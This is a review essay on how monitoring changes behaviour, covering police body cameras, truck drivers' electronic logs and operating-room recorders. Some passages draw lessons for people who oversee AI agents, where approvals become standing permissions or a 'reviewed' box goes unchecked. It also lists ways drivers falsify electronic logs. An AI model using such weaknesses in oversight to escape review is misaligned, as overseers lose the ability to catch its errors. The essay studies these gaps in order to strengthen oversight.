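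Problems with the trial also make the percentages less reliable. A new commander merged or disbanded several units halfway through, and some units stayed in the same group for the whole year, so lasting differences between units could have affected the results. Vehicle patrols joined late at the commander's request and contributed 1,250 shifts with cameras but only 129 without. Still, these problems don't obviously explain why all three kinds of incident fell.

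Magaloni and colleagues also report that the withdrawal largely disappeared on shifts where officers switched their cameras on. This comparison is hard to interpret because officers were supposed to switch them on when something happened, so a quiet shift would produce no recording even if the cameras had no effect on behaviour.

Officers' discretion over when to record also affected whose work the footage showed. Officers who said they had wounded someone with a firearm on duty recorded less, while those who had met more hostility from residents recorded more, possibly because they wanted proof of how people treated them. An archive built this way will contain too little of the conduct that the people who set it up most wanted to see.

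An overseer of AI agents usually can't ignore a request, because the agent waits until somebody answers. But they may be able to give the agent standing permission for a class of commands, which leaves no individual approvals to log. They could also stop giving the agent difficult work. These are analogies to Rocinha rather than findings about overseers, but in either case a company that counts only logged mistakes would see an improvement.

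### Where enforcement rose instead

Officers with cameras don't become less active everywhere. In Mesa, Arizona, a study of nearly 3,700 field reports from 100 officers found that those with cameras searched and arrested people less often, but started more encounters and issued more citations. Ariel and colleagues interpret this as officers being more cautious about invasive tactics but more active overall. The evidence is weaker than they suggest. They describe the study as randomised, but Lum and colleagues classify it as a matched comparison that included some volunteers, and the officers filled in the reports themselves.

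In the Las Vegas trial, which randomly assigned cameras among 416 volunteer officers, Braga, Sousa and colleagues found that officers with cameras made more arrests and issued more citations. One possible reason, which Lum and colleagues mention, is that officers apply the law more literally and use less discretion on camera. If somebody watches the footage, letting a driver off with an informal warning is harder to defend than issuing a citation for a real offence.

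This fits the threshold model, in which people move towards whichever choice attracts less blame. In Rocinha, officers could usually avoid blame by doing nothing. But an officer already talking to an offender on camera may risk more blame by being lenient than by enforcing the law, so increased enforcement can also be defensive.

### Santa Catarina: less force during the same kind of call

A second Brazilian trial found much more restraint. In *De-escalation technology*, Fetzer, Souza and colleagues (2021) assigned cameras to 150 of about 450 officers in the state of Santa Catarina for twelve weeks. The use of force was 61% less likely at dispatches where at least one officer present had a camera. Officers also forwarded 9% more reports to the investigative police, and their reports mentioned victims about 20% more often.

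Almost all of the improvement came from dispatches that the police had classified beforehand as low-risk, with no weapon, no life-threatening injury, no suspect still present and no expected unrest. Fetzer and colleagues conclude that cameras help to prevent escalation but do little once a situation is dangerous. Officers recorded only 24% of treated dispatches, partly because many involved no interaction with citizens. This suggests that a camera doesn't have to run constantly to have an effect.

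The findings of the two Brazilian trials may be compatible. Fetzer and colleagues studied what happened once officers were dispatched, so their analysis would miss encounters that officers chose not to start. Magaloni and colleagues measured whether a shift registered any incident at all. Cameras could make officers gentler in the encounters they have and also lead them to have fewer, and neither analysis alone would reveal both effects.

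Fetzer and colleagues also argue that many earlier trials found no effect because of how they were designed. Officers often work in pairs. If a third of officers have cameras and pairs form at random, 1 − (2/3)² = 56% of pairs will have at least one camera, close to the 58% in their own trial. Officers without cameras therefore often work beside officers who have them, and may behave just as carefully. A study that compares the two groups will then underestimate the effect of cameras.

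They showed this with their own data. The reduction in use of force was 61% when they compared dispatches, 33% when they compared officers day by day, and a statistically insignificant 9.5% when they compared days with cameras to randomly chosen days without them. Lum and colleagues also judged that at least 80% of the studies they reviewed probably had some mixing between the groups.

Mixing officers with and without cameras on the same calls probably doesn't explain all the null results. In Washington, about a third of calls involved only officers without cameras, a third only officers with them, and a third both. Officers without a camera therefore had one nearby on roughly half their calls. If any camera at the scene reduces force by 20%, the rate of force would fall from 100 to 80 for officers with cameras and to 90 for those without, so the measured reduction would be 11%. Mixing would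 hide almost half of the effect, but it wouldn't turn it into the slight increase that Yokum and colleagues estimated. They also saw no drop in force in either group after the cameras arrived.

Comparing whole departments avoids the problem of officers with cameras working alongside colleagues without them. The Council on Criminal Justice's *Body-Worn Cameras* (2021) describes a study of 96 New Jersey agencies in which those that adopted cameras used 20% less non-fatal force. But the study didn't assign cameras at random, and a department that buys them may be introducing other reforms too.

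### Recording the supervisor too

In Rocinha, the researchers also gave cameras to the two field supervisors in randomly chosen weeks between February and July. The probability of a registered incident during a shift rose from 1% to 4% when the supervisors wore cameras. It was also higher when both supervisors and officers wore cameras than when only officers did. Magaloni and colleagues think the cameras made supervisors feel they had to do their own job better, so the supervisors pushed officers to be more active.

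This result depends on two people, so anything unusual about a few of their weeks could have influenced it. A rise in registered incidents also doesn't prove that policing got better, because supervisors who want to look busy may encourage officers to register trivial incidents.

Rank had a different effect in Santa Catarina. Cameras reduced negative interactions only when a junior officer wore one, and senior officers recorded 23% fewer of their dispatches. Fetzer and colleagues suggest that junior officers care more about their career prospects, and that a camera lets them monitor the senior officers beside them. If the second explanation is right, a recording can protect a subordinate from a superior's bad habits.

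Oversight records could similarly cover the people who decide how overseers work. A log of an engineer's clicks doesn't show who set the engineer's workload. Recording the manager's decisions about staffing and deadlines might make blame fairer and give the manager a reason to change those decisions. No trial described here tests this, and the evidence from Rocinha is suggestive at best.

### Why fewer complaints need not mean better conduct

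Complaints against officers are the only outcome that cameras seem to reduce reliably, but they could fall for several reasons. Officers may treat people better, or people may behave better towards officers. People may also not complain because the footage could embarrass them, or because they doubt that the incident will look serious enough on it. Lum and colleagues can't tell which of these explains the average fall of 16.6%.

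Suppose officers mistreat 20 people in a month and 10 of those people complain. If cameras reduce the share who complain from 50% to 42% without changing how officers behave, the department receives 8.4 complaints, a 16% fall. Complaints would also fall by about 16% if officers had 16% fewer encounters and treated people exactly as before.

A New York trial summarised by the Council on Criminal Justice found 21% fewer complaints from the public but no reduction in the use of force. Officers' conduct may still have improved, because most complaints may not be about force and officers may have become more polite. Several studies also found that people often don't notice or remember whether an officer had a camera, which is some evidence that cameras don't simply intimidate complainants. But a person who didn't notice the camera may still learn about the footage when they try to complain.

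Fewer complaints can still save money. The Las Vegas police department gained an estimated $4,006 per camera user a year, mostly because investigators spent less time on complaints. This is a good reason to buy cameras, but it would apply even if officers treated people no better than before.

### When the camera changes what officers write down

Officers with cameras in New York reported 39% more stops than those without, but they probably didn't stop more people. Their reported stops were less likely to be lawful or to lead to a summons, and the researchers concluded that officers had started to report stops they would previously have left out. In Los Angeles, the police department's inspector general found videos of many stops that had no paperwork.

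This complicates the studies of force, most of which rely on officers' own reports. Without cameras, officers might use force 100 times and report 80. If cameras reduce the true number to 90 but make officers report 90% of them, the official count rises from 80 to 81. Lum and colleagues consider this bias likely. Yokum and colleagues doubt that it explains the results in Washington, because they find it implausible that cameras would greatly reduce unreported force while barely changing reported force.

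Cameras thus seem to have made the written record more complete in New York and Santa Catarina, but possibly less complete in Rocinha. A plausible reason is that officers in Rocinha could omit both the video and the report, so neither would contradict the other. A second record encourages honesty only if the person can't suppress both records. In Santa Catarina, the improvement in reporting persisted even on days when officers had no cameras, but the reduction in force did not persist on those days.

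Officers can also use footage to shape a report. If an officer watches the video before making a statement, they may describe what the camera caught rather than what they knew when they acted. Supporters of letting officers watch first argue that it makes the statement more accurate. The Council on Criminal Justice recommends taking a statement before the officer watches the video and letting them amend it afterwards. An engineer asked to explain an approval after an outage could likewise fit the explanation to the log, which is one argument for storing the original reason separately from any later correction.

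Newer cameras can turn on automatically when an officer leaves the car, draws a weapon or stands near a colleague who is recording. Magaloni and colleagues suggest going further in places like Rio by letting the main station control the cameras. Either change would give officers less control over what the cameras record, but they could still avoid encounters, and someone would still have to watch the footage.

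Software may soon review much of the footage from body cameras. Jefferys and colleagues expect automated analysis to let researchers measure how officers speak to people without months of manual review. That could help to settle whether a fall in complaints reflects better conduct. Officers who now assume that nobody will ever see footage of an ordinary shift would also have to assume that software will assess all of it. Whether this would make them more considerate or less active probably depends on what their superiors do with the scores.

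## What did electronic logs do to truck drivers' hours, speed and crashes?

Electronic logs greatly reduced how often American truck drivers broke the limits on their working hours, but nobody has shown that this prevented crashes. Owner-operators, who drive their own trucks, probably also began to drive less safely. Trucking is a good place to see what people do when they can't easily avoid being recorded, because a truck's log starts when the wheels turn, whereas a police officer can leave a body camera off.

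### Hours limits, pay by the mile and paper logs

Federal rules let a truck driver drive for at most 11 hours, all within 14 hours of coming on duty. The driver must then take 10 hours off. Repairs, loading and waiting count towards the 14 hours. FreightWaves' *Federal law designed to make trucking safer may have aggravated worst issues* follows Lisa and Lee Schmitt, a couple who came on duty in Minnesota at 9 a.m. to collect a load of eggs. A trailer repair and slow loading kept them there until 2 p.m., and they had to stop driving by 11 p.m. The delay used up five of their 14 hours, and they earned nothing for it because, like nearly all American truck drivers, they are paid only for the miles they drive.

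The government has limited drivers' hours since the 1930s, and for most of that time drivers recorded their own hours. A driver who ran 30 minutes over could write down a different number. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety had asked for automatic recorders for more than 29 years, according to its *Electronic log mandate is finally on the books* (2016), because drivers could falsify paper logs to hide long days. Lee Schmitt admitted to FreightWaves that drivers went over the limit but said "99% of the people would go to bed when they were tired".

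An electronic logging device connects to the engine, records when the truck is moving, and assigns that driving time to whoever has logged in. The driver still enters everything else by hand, such as whether a long stop was rest or work at a warehouse. Drivers can correct entries but must attach a note explaining the change. Land Line, the magazine of the owner-operators' association, points out that paper logs worked in 15-minute steps, while the devices track drivers to the second.

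Congress ordered the switch to electronic logs in 2012, and *Electronic Logging Devices and Hours of Service Supporting Documents* (2015), a rule from the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), set out the details. Inspectors began to enforce the mandate lightly on 18 December 2017 and strictly, with heavier penalties, on 1 April 2018. The logs are a form of blame-oriented recording because inspectors use them at the roadside to fine drivers and take them off the road. The government had forecast that the devices would prevent 1,844 crashes, 562 injuries and 26 deaths a year.

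### What changed at small carriers

The main evaluation is *Unintended responses to IT‐enabled monitoring* (Scott, Balthrop and Miller, 2021). Many of the largest trucking companies had installed electronic logs years before the mandate, so it changed little for them, while most small ones had waited. The paper uses a difference-in-differences design, which subtracts the change at the large carriers from the change at the small ones. This removes the effect of anything that affects both equally, such as a harsh winter. The control group was eight large carriers, according to a summary by Walton College, the business school where Balthrop worked. The data covered four million roadside inspections and all federally recordable crashes between January 2017 and the start of September 2018.

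The fall in hours violations is the clearest result. In MH&L News' *Did the ELD Mandate Reduce Accidents?*, the researchers count a violation as intentional if the driver had a false log, had no log or exceeded a driving limit. Inspectors found intentional violations in 10.6% of inspections of owner-operators before the mandate, 8.0% under light enforcement and 6.0% under strict enforcement. Some of the fall may be only because devices now keep logs for drivers who would have kept none. But the devices also make violations easier to spot, which should have raised the figures, so drivers probably did work fewer illegal hours.

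Unsafe driving increased while hours violations fell. Owner-operators committed an average of 248 unsafe-driving violations a week, such as speeding or following too closely, in the first eight months of 2017 and 356 a week in the same months of 2018, an increase of 43%. The increase at large carriers was 6.5%. In the published estimates, which account for changes in a control group, single-truck carriers had 43% fewer hours violations and 26% more unsafe-driving violations.

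An earlier draft of the study, which Overdrive's *Study* reported in detail, gives weekly averages by company size. The table compares 2017, before the mandate, with the five months of strict enforcement.

| Trucks in the company | Crashes a week before | Crashes a week after | Change in crashes | Change in unsafe-driving violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner-operators | 154 | 160 | +4% | +35% |
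| 2–6 | 242 | 247 | +2% | +17.5% |
| 7–20 | 254 | 261 | +3% | +11% |
| 21–100 | 373 | 369 | −1% | +14% |
| 101–1,000 | 374 | 361 | −3% | +6% |
| Over 1,000 | 244 | 240 | −2% | +12% |

Unsafe-driving violations also rose 12% at companies with more than 1,000 trucks, although most of them had already used the devices for years. So the mandate probably doesn't explain all of the 35% rise among owner-operators. In these raw figures, only companies with six trucks or fewer differ clearly from the largest ones.

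### Why a log of hours could make drivers speed

The mandate made it harder to drive extra hours but didn't change drivers' pay per mile. Suppose an owner-operator averages 55 miles an hour and used to drive 11.5 hours a day while logging 11, covering 632.5 miles. If they now stop at 11 hours, they cover 605 miles and lose 27.5 miles of pay, or about $64 at the average rate of $2.34 a mile that FreightWaves cites. To earn the same in 11 hours, they have to average 57.5 miles an hour. They can't go faster in a traffic jam, so they have to make up the difference on the open road.

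Electronic logs don't penalise speeding. The mandate made it riskier for drivers to cheat on their hours, but not to speed, since police could already stop speeding trucks. Criminologists call a shift from one offence to another "offense displacement", and Holmstrom and Milgrom's multitask model predicts it. Alex Scott told FreightWaves that some drivers had announced they would be "racing against the clock". In an interview for *ELD Mandate* (Lockridge, 2022), Balthrop said that a driver who sees 20 minutes left on the dashboard has a reason to rush.

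Drivers over their hours limit may also have been less dangerous than the forecast assumed. Heavy Duty Trucking's *ELD Adoption Fails to Reduce Truck Accidents, Study Says* (2019) quotes the draft's argument that these drivers were already extra cautious because a crash would expose them to greater legal liability. The draft also cites estimates that fatigue causes between 1.4% and just under 4% of truck crashes. If these are right, ending illegal hours could prevent only a small share of crashes, and a modest increase in speeding could offset that gain.

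A company could create the same problem for people who oversee AI agents. If it enforced a minimum review time for every request but kept the daily quota, overseers would have to save time elsewhere, perhaps by no longer checking what the agent did after they approved a request. This is an analogy, but the conditions are similar because the log records one use of time and the pressure to finish the work stays the same.

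### Did speeding really go up?

Steve Bryan, who ran the trucking data firm Vigillo, told the trade magazine CCJ that he had found the opposite. He compared the eight months before 1 April 2018 with the eight months after and saw "a very dramatic decrease in speeding violations" across the industry. He credited telematics, the tracking systems that companies often buy with the logging device and that can show managers a truck's speed. He didn't dispute the findings on crashes.

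Bryan's explanation makes sense for a company driver whose manager looks at the speed data, but less sense for an owner-operator, who has no manager. Both accounts could therefore be right about different drivers, and the difference would depend on who reviews the recording rather than on the device.

But this can't fully reconcile the two sets of figures, because Scott and colleagues' raw counts rose at companies of every size. The dates may explain more, because Bryan's "before" period includes more than three months when the mandate was already in force. If drivers began to rush in December 2017, his baseline already includes part of the increase. He also compared autumn and winter with spring, summer and autumn, while the 43% figure is based on the same months in two years. Finally, he covered the whole industry, including retailers and manufacturers that run their own trucks, while the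 study covered only carriers for hire.

Scott and colleagues' result deserves more weight because they had a control group and offered their data to anyone who wanted to check it. The result still depends on what officers choose to write down. According to a Transportation Department report to Congress, described in FreightWaves' *DOT*, officials now spend less time checking logs and can concentrate on other safety matters. Some of the extra violations at small carriers may therefore come from officers having more time to look for them.

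### How strong is the crash result?

There is fairly good evidence that the mandate didn't greatly reduce crashes, but only weak evidence that it increased them. Even the forecast reduction of 1,844 crashes a year would have been hard to see in the national totals, because it amounts to about 35 a week, or 2% of the 1,717 weekly crashes before the mandate. The weekly average rose to 1,912 during light enforcement, which covered the winter, and fell back to 1,703 afterwards.

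The logs' effect should be easier to find among the companies that had to change. But crashes at carriers with 20 trucks or fewer rose from 650 a week to 668, while crashes at carriers with more than 100 trucks fell from 618 to 601. This is the opposite of what the forecast implied, although differences of this size could have other causes. If the smaller carriers had accounted for the whole forecast reduction, their crashes would have fallen by about 5%, to 615 a week.

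The most obvious confounder is mileage. Overdrive criticised the draft for not controlling for miles driven or for who was at fault. The researchers in effect answered the first point by including a national index of freight volumes and the number of registered carriers, but neither measure would show whether small carriers drove a larger share of the miles in 2018. The increase in crashes for owner-operators also depends on the months compared. It is 4% in the table, but 11.6% when the researchers compare January to August 2018 with the same months of 2017.

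The owner-operators' association raised two further problems in Land Line's *ELD mandate hasn’t reduced crashes, study reveals*. States can take months to send in their data, and many trucks are exempt from the mandate. The delays probably make the finding stronger, since missing reports would make the 2018 crash count too low. The exemptions mean that some small carriers never had to install a device, so the study may understate any effect, good or bad.

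According to the abstract of the published paper, crashes at small firms did not fall relative to large firms "and may have increased". This more cautious wording is a better summary than the draft's estimate of between 2,290 and 3,266 additional crashes a year.

Later research hasn't found a safety benefit either. *Efficacy of Electronic Monitoring* (Elking, 2022) used a difference-in-differences design and found no reduction in road deaths, and possibly an increase. A reduction of 26 deaths would be very hard to detect among the thousands of truck-crash deaths each year, so the result is stronger evidence against a large benefit than against a small one. In its own report, the Transportation Department concluded that it couldn't separate the mandate's effect on safety from the effects of the pandemic, new hours rules in 2020 and a new drug-testing database.

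The government justified the electronic log mandate partly by the crashes it would prevent, so it is reasonable to ask whether it prevented them. Some people in the industry think crashes are the wrong test. In *Compliance does not, and never will, equal safety*, Heller and Sanner of the Truckload Carriers Association objected to press articles that described fewer crashes as the mandate's overarching goal.

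Studies from before the mandate linked the devices to fewer crashes at larger firms. But those firms had chosen to buy them, and a firm that wants to manage its drivers' hours may well be safer in other ways. As with the police officers who volunteered for cameras, results from firms that chose the devices may not apply to firms required to use them.

### How drivers falsify an automatic log

The fall in hours violations may also overstate how much behaviour changed, because some drivers learned to cheat the new devices. The regulator's narrower measure, the share of inspections with an hours violation, fell from 1.19% in December 2017 to 0.52% in November 2018, according to FreightWaves' *Research reveals mixed ELD safety effects*. By December 2021 it had risen to about 0.77%. Changes to the hours rules could explain some of that rise, and these figures don't include cheating that inspectors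 missed.

FreightWaves' *The 2026 CVSA Roadcheck Opened Yesterday* (2026) reports that inspectors recorded 58,382 violations for false logs in 2025, making this the second most common driver violation. The Commercial Vehicle Safety Alliance, which organises the annual inspection campaign, acknowledges that some of these drivers had misunderstood the rules rather than lied. The penalties are the same either way, and falsifying an electronic record can cost between $3,000 and $10,000.

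The simplest ways to falsify an electronic log use the parts that people still control. A driver can enter hours of unloading as rest, or edit an entry afterwards. They can log out and keep driving, which leaves the driving time recorded without a driver's name. They can also log in as someone else, such as a relative or an invented co-driver, to split an illegally long day between two people. Inspectors compare the log with fuel receipts, toll records and delivery papers, and look for suspiciously regular logs.

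Tampering with the device itself is harder to catch. Carrier Atlas, a trucking site, describes "chameleon" devices that are on the regulator's approved list but allow unauthorised editing or let drivers exceed their permitted hours. It says nobody knows how many there are. In May 2026 Overdrive reported that inspectors were "behind the curve" on overseas services that hack logs for drivers.

Part of the problem is that drivers or their employers choose the logging device. Manufacturers have certified their own devices, so a device that makes cheating easy can attract customers for that reason. Companies that log approvals of AI agents should watch for the same conflict if the team under review picks the logging software.

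The regulator, FMCSA, has responded by vetting new devices more strictly and removing more of the old ones. Revocations rose 80% in 2025, and FMCSA removed another 27 devices between January and mid-May 2026. Carriers have 60 days to replace a revoked device, after which inspectors treat the truck as having none. By September, CCJ described the removals as a threat to "shadow capacity", meaning deliveries that companies could make only because their drivers' logs were false. If enough capacity disappears for shippers to notice, a lot of illegal driving must have continued behind logs that looked legal.

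Drivers can also legally avoid the devices by using trucks from before the 2000 model year, an exemption the U.S. Department of Transportation (2026) affirmed in May. The department has also begun a pilot programme that lets drivers pause the 14-hour clock for between 30 minutes and three hours. If drivers speed because warehouse delays use up their 14 hours, those who can pause the clock should have less reason to speed. The pilot could therefore test that explanation better than another year of violation counts.

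### Who gets to correct the record

A safety record can mislead even when nobody falsifies it. Carriers can ask FMCSA to leave crashes they could not have prevented out of their safety scores. In an earlier study that Lockridge describes, Scott and Balthrop found that carriers with one truck disputed 23 of their 15,935 crashes (0.1%), while carriers with more than 5,000 trucks disputed 763 of 8,291 (9.2%).

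Balthrop's explanation is that a person who drives full time has no staff to file appeals. The corrections made large firms look 25% safer relative to independent drivers, but didn't make the data better at predicting future crashes. A right to annotate or contest an oversight record could have the same flaw if senior engineers have time to explain their doubtful approvals but a contractor handling three hundred requests a day doesn't.

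### How drivers and managers adapted

Karen Levy, a Cornell professor who studied surveillance in trucking for the book *Data Driven*, argues that minor rule-breaking had made a rigid system workable. An extra 20 minutes could get a driver past a traffic jam to a safe parking place. In Truckers News' *New book considers the impact of electronic logging devices on drivers*, Levy describes drivers who took the device to mean "we don't trust you to tell the truth". Many of them thought the industry's real problems were low pay and long waits at warehouses, which the log did not fix.

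Once trucking companies had to buy logging devices, they found it easy to add other kinds of monitoring to them. LPE Project's *Labor Under Many Eyes* compares the mandate to a law requiring everyone to own a phone, which would in practice also spread cameras and location tracking, since most phones have both. FMCSA had foreseen some of these added uses, and its 2015 rule includes measures against companies using the devices to harass drivers.

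Drivers disagree about whether the log protects them from their bosses. Some told the government that the log had stopped dispatchers from pushing them past the legal limit. But in a survey by the owner-operators' association, 78% of members said that since the mandate they had felt more pressure to drive when they thought it better to stop, and 69% felt more pressure to drive in unsafe road conditions. The association had argued against the mandate, so its members may have been inclined to blame the device. Both reports could be accurate. A driver who has reached 11 hours can point to the log and refuse to go on, but a tired driver with two legal hours left has no record that supports stopping.

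How managers use the data also seems to matter. *Do Truck Safety Technologies Improve Driver Behavior?* (Hazarika and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 25 managers about monitoring and automation in trucks. It concludes that the technology improves safety when managers use it for coaching, and that drivers tend to avoid systems they find intrusive or out of touch with conditions on the road. Video helped because drivers could see what had happened instead of arguing about it. These findings are weaker evidence than the inspection data because they rest mostly on managers' impressions of their own programmes, with some follow-up from drivers. But they are consistent with Bryan's view that drivers tend to slow down once their company can see their speed.

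## Do cameras in the operating room make surgical teams more careful?

Cameras in the operating room seem to make surgical teams do safety checks more thoroughly when someone watches the video and quickly tells the team what it missed. There is much less evidence that recording alone has this effect, and no study described here shows that patients had fewer complications. Most of the evidence comes from hospitals that promised not to use the footage against individuals. In South Korea, by contrast, patients have been able to demand a recording since 2023, and it may later be used as evidence against the surgeon.

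### What the recorders capture and what hospitals promise

The best-known recorder is the OR Black Box, which the surgeon Teodor Grantcharov invented, modelling it on aviation safety. It captures people's performance, distractions, the patient's vital signs and equipment failures, according to Stanford Medicine (2022). More than two dozen American and Canadian hospitals had one by January 2024, according to *AI “Black Box” Placed in More Hospital Operating Rooms to Improve Safety* (2024) by its maker, Surgical Safety Technologies. The software blurs faces and turns bodies into cartoon figures, and the company's stated aim is to prevent mishaps rather than assign blame.

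Hospitals also typically delete the recordings within about 30 days and don't score individuals. These rules make the recording learning-oriented, at least on paper. Blurring offers less protection from colleagues, because they can look up who was working in the room that day.

Some hospitals let staff withdraw a recording. Boet, Etherington and colleagues (2021), in *Implementation of the Operating Room Black Box Research Program*, describe the recorder at the Ottawa Hospital, where patients and clinicians had four chances to opt out, the last up to 48 hours after the operation. The research ethics board agreed that the recorder should always capture critical situations because they offer important lessons, but staff could still withdraw those recordings afterwards.

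Staff who can withdraw a recording after an operation have more discretion than a police officer who chooses when to turn on a camera, because they already know how the operation went. Suppose a hospital records 100 operations, of which 10 go badly, and staff withdraw half of the bad ones. The archive then holds 95 operations, 5 of them bad, and the rate of serious problems appears to be 5.3% instead of 10%. But fewer staff might have agreed to the recorder without a right to withdraw. The clinicians Boet and colleagues interviewed worried most about privacy and legal consequences, and said they were willing to take part because they trusted the lead researcher.

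### The Long Island trial

The best evidence on cameras and care comes from a cluster-randomised trial at Long Island Jewish Medical Center in New York in 2013 and 2014. Researchers randomly chose which operating rooms would get immediate feedback, to test whether it would make teams use the World Health Organization's surgical safety checklist properly. The checklist has three parts: a sign-in before anaesthesia, a time-out just before the first incision, and a sign-out before the operation ends.

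The hospital's parent organisation had adopted the checklist in 2007, and auditors who visited operating rooms at random found almost perfect compliance. But the hospitals still had "never events", mistakes that should never happen, such as leaving a sponge inside a patient. So in spring 2013 managers designed a stricter procedure that required the team to read aloud from a printed script and respond to each item.

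The researchers put cameras in all 23 operating rooms of the main surgical suite. They sent the video to Arrowsight, a company that also audits fast-food restaurants and meatpacking plants, where ten people reviewed it every two minutes. The cameras didn't show the surgical site, and the auditors received blurred pictures without sound. Arrowsight deleted the video after each audit. To pass a check, the surgeon, a nurse and an anaesthesia provider all had to take part without distraction, use the script and do things in the right order. They also had to spend at least 60 seconds on the time-out and 30 seconds on each of the other two checks.

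For the first two months, the auditors only measured compliance. The hospital then retrained all staff in October 2013. From mid-November to mid-February, only randomly chosen rooms received feedback. Screens in the hallways and lounges showed each room's results, and staff received texts such as "time out failed" within three minutes of an audit. A support team also contacted any room that failed a check so that the staff there could repeat it. In the final two months, every room received feedback.

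| Share of checks passed | Before retraining, all rooms | Rooms without feedback | Rooms with feedback | Final phase, feedback in all rooms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-in | 25% | 40% | 64% | 91% |
| Time-out | 16% | 63% or 77% | 84% | 95% |
| Sign-out | 32% | 51% | 66% or 68% | 84% |
| Operations | 1,886 | 2,693 in both groups together | | 2,001 |

The published paper gives two figures for time-outs without feedback, 77% in the abstract and 62.7% in the main text. Feedback added about 22 percentage points to the main-text figure but only 7 to the one in the abstract.

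The lower figure is probably right, because it better fits the paper's finding that feedback multiplied the odds of passing a time-out (passes per failure) by 3.37. The odds were 84.4/15.6 = 5.4 with feedback and, on the lower figure, 62.7/37.3 = 1.7 without it, a ratio of 3.2. The higher figure gives a ratio of only 1.6. This comparison isn't conclusive, because the reported ratio also adjusts for differences between rooms before the trial, and the same calculation fits the sign-out figures less well. Feedback had a statistically significant effect on all three checks.

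### What the cameras did without feedback

The trial can't measure the effect of recording, because every room had cameras. But recording alone wasn't enough to make teams follow the new procedure, since they failed most of their checks in the first two months, when the cameras were already running.

Those early scores may make the staff look more careless than they were. The hospital had recently tightened the procedure and didn't retrain people until October, so some teams may have failed because they didn't know the new rules. Retraining could also explain much of the later improvement in rooms without feedback. Staff moved between rooms, so a nurse who had learned from feedback in one room could bring the habit to a room without feedback. This would make the measured effect of feedback too small, as with police officers who worked beside colleagues with cameras.

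The comparison between rooms with and without feedback is more reliable than the rise from 16% to 95%, because both groups were measured over the same months and their staff had received the same retraining. The high scores in the final phase suggest the improvement lasted, but that phase had no comparison group.

It is less clear how much of the improvement came from greater care. The auditors watched video without sound, so a team could pass by standing still with the script for a minute while the nurse read out the wrong patient's details. The researchers acknowledged that the video couldn't confirm that a team had addressed each item, but argued that many teams had failed in more basic ways that it could show, such as not taking part at all. That argument is reasonable for the first improvements, but it gets weaker as the scores approach 100%, because the remaining failures are more likely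 to be ones that a camera can't see.

Teams could also repeat a failed check, which makes the scores harder to interpret. If auditors counted the second attempt, part of the increase came from teams correcting mistakes rather than doing the check right the first time. Patients benefit from a corrected check too, but a hospital that turned the alerts off might lose that part of the gain immediately.

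The trial also couldn't establish whether patients were safer. The suite had no wrong-site operations and no objects left inside patients during the study, but such events are so rare that there would probably have been none anyway. Arrowsight funded the study and employed the people who scored the checks, although the scorers didn't know which rooms were in which group.

Feedback also reduced the average gap between scheduled operations from 48.1 to 41.4 minutes, but didn't significantly change the gap between unscheduled ones. A team that wants to start the next operation sooner has a reason to rush its checks, but the hospital measured both speed and checks, and both improved. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model gives more reason to worry about duties that the screens didn't display, such as listening to the answers.

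The researchers thought staff accepted the cameras because the hospital measured teams rather than individuals and responded to failures without punishment. They called the focus on teams critical for getting support. Every room had these protections, so the trial doesn't show whether feedback would have worked less well if managers had also used it for discipline.

A company could copy the trial's quick feedback more easily than its protections. If an overseer approved an agent's request without opening the file it would change, the company could alert them within minutes, while there was still time to reverse the action. But a team score wouldn't keep the overseer anonymous, because usually only one person approves a request. The trial doesn't show whether quick feedback still helps when it identifies an individual.

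### When the written record is better than the practice

A written record can make a badly done check look well done. The Danish study *Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?* (Møller, Sørensen and colleagues, 2025) compared OR Black Box video of 45 gynaecological operations with staff entries in the patients' medical records. Checklist quality was 89% according to the records but 47% according to the video.

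Teams did the checklist's sign-in and time-out in every operation and its sign-out in 80%. But their engagement averaged 76% and ranged from 45% to 94%, so a log that recorded only whether a check took place would have looked nearly perfect.

A nurse who hears the surgeon mumble "yes" to three questions at once may sincerely tick all three boxes, so the gap needn't mean that anyone lied. The two scores also come from different kinds of evidence, and some of the gap may reflect what each could measure. The sample is small, all the operations were planned in advance, and Grantcharov, who invented the recorder, co-wrote the paper. Even so, a gap of 42 percentage points would be hard to explain by differences in scoring alone.

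The teams in this study were on camera throughout, and the video still showed poor checks. This fits the first two months on Long Island, when cameras were running but teams got no feedback. Neither study compared recorded with unrecorded teams, so recording may have helped somewhat.

The near-perfect scores from Long Island's earlier audits may also reflect the auditors' presence in the room, since a team that sees an auditor arrive has an obvious reason to take out the checklist. But those auditors also applied the older, easier standard, so we can't attribute the whole difference between their scores and the video scores to teams changing their behaviour in front of an auditor.

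For people who oversee AI agents, the equivalent of the ticked box is a field that says "I have reviewed this change". If the medical records are any guide, a completed field will be poor evidence that the review took place. Comparing it with a second source, such as a log of which files the overseer opened, would make discrepancies easier to notice.

### Do microphones make surgeons concentrate or fall silent?

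Sound may change behaviour more than pictures do. *Audio-video recording during laparoscopic surgery reduces irrelevant conversation between surgeons* (Bergström, Larsson and Stenberg, 2018) compared 20 keyhole operations in Sweden that were recorded only on video, from inside the patient's body, with 21 later ones in which the surgeon and assistant also wore microphones. An observer in the room timed conversation unrelated to the operation with a stopwatch. The median fell from 160 seconds to 62, or from 4.2% of the operating time to 1.4%.

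This suggests that surgeons became more focused, but doesn't show that they operated better. Something went wrong, usually a minor injury such as a punctured gallbladder, in 6 of the 20 operations without microphones and 8 of the 21 with them. Chance could easily explain that difference, and the study was far too small to detect a realistic change in complications. It also wasn't randomised, and the observer knew which operations had microphones, though the surgeons didn't know what the study was measuring.

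It is also unclear whether less chatting is good for patients. Bergström and colleagues cite research that linked irrelevant talk while surgeons close the abdomen to more wound infections, but many surgeons believe some small talk helps them stay at ease during a long operation. A more serious risk is that people will also say less about the operation itself. A trainee may not ask a basic question, for example, because they don't want it on tape. Bergström and colleagues counted how often the surgeon corrected the assistant and found no significant difference, which is mildly reassuring.

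Walsh, Kearns and colleagues (2023) reviewed 25 publications for *Ethical perspectives on surgical video recording for patients, surgeons and society*. Three contained warnings that recording could inhibit open discussion, and four described how being watched could make people either more attentive or more anxious and theatrical. Only one was a randomised trial, and most were opinion pieces or other low-grade evidence, so the review is more useful as a list of possible effects than as evidence of how often they occur.

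### What staff expect from being recorded

Surveys suggest that staff object more to being blamed than to being recorded. *Current perspectives on video and audio recording inside the surgical operating room* (van de Graaf, Eryigit and Lange, 2020) surveyed 679 Dutch surgeons, urologists, gynaecologists and trainees. About 36% objected to video recording in the context of improving the quality of care, but 53% objected in the context of legal liability.

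The Dutch respondents also expected microphones to affect them more than cameras, and expected to change their general behaviour more than their surgery.

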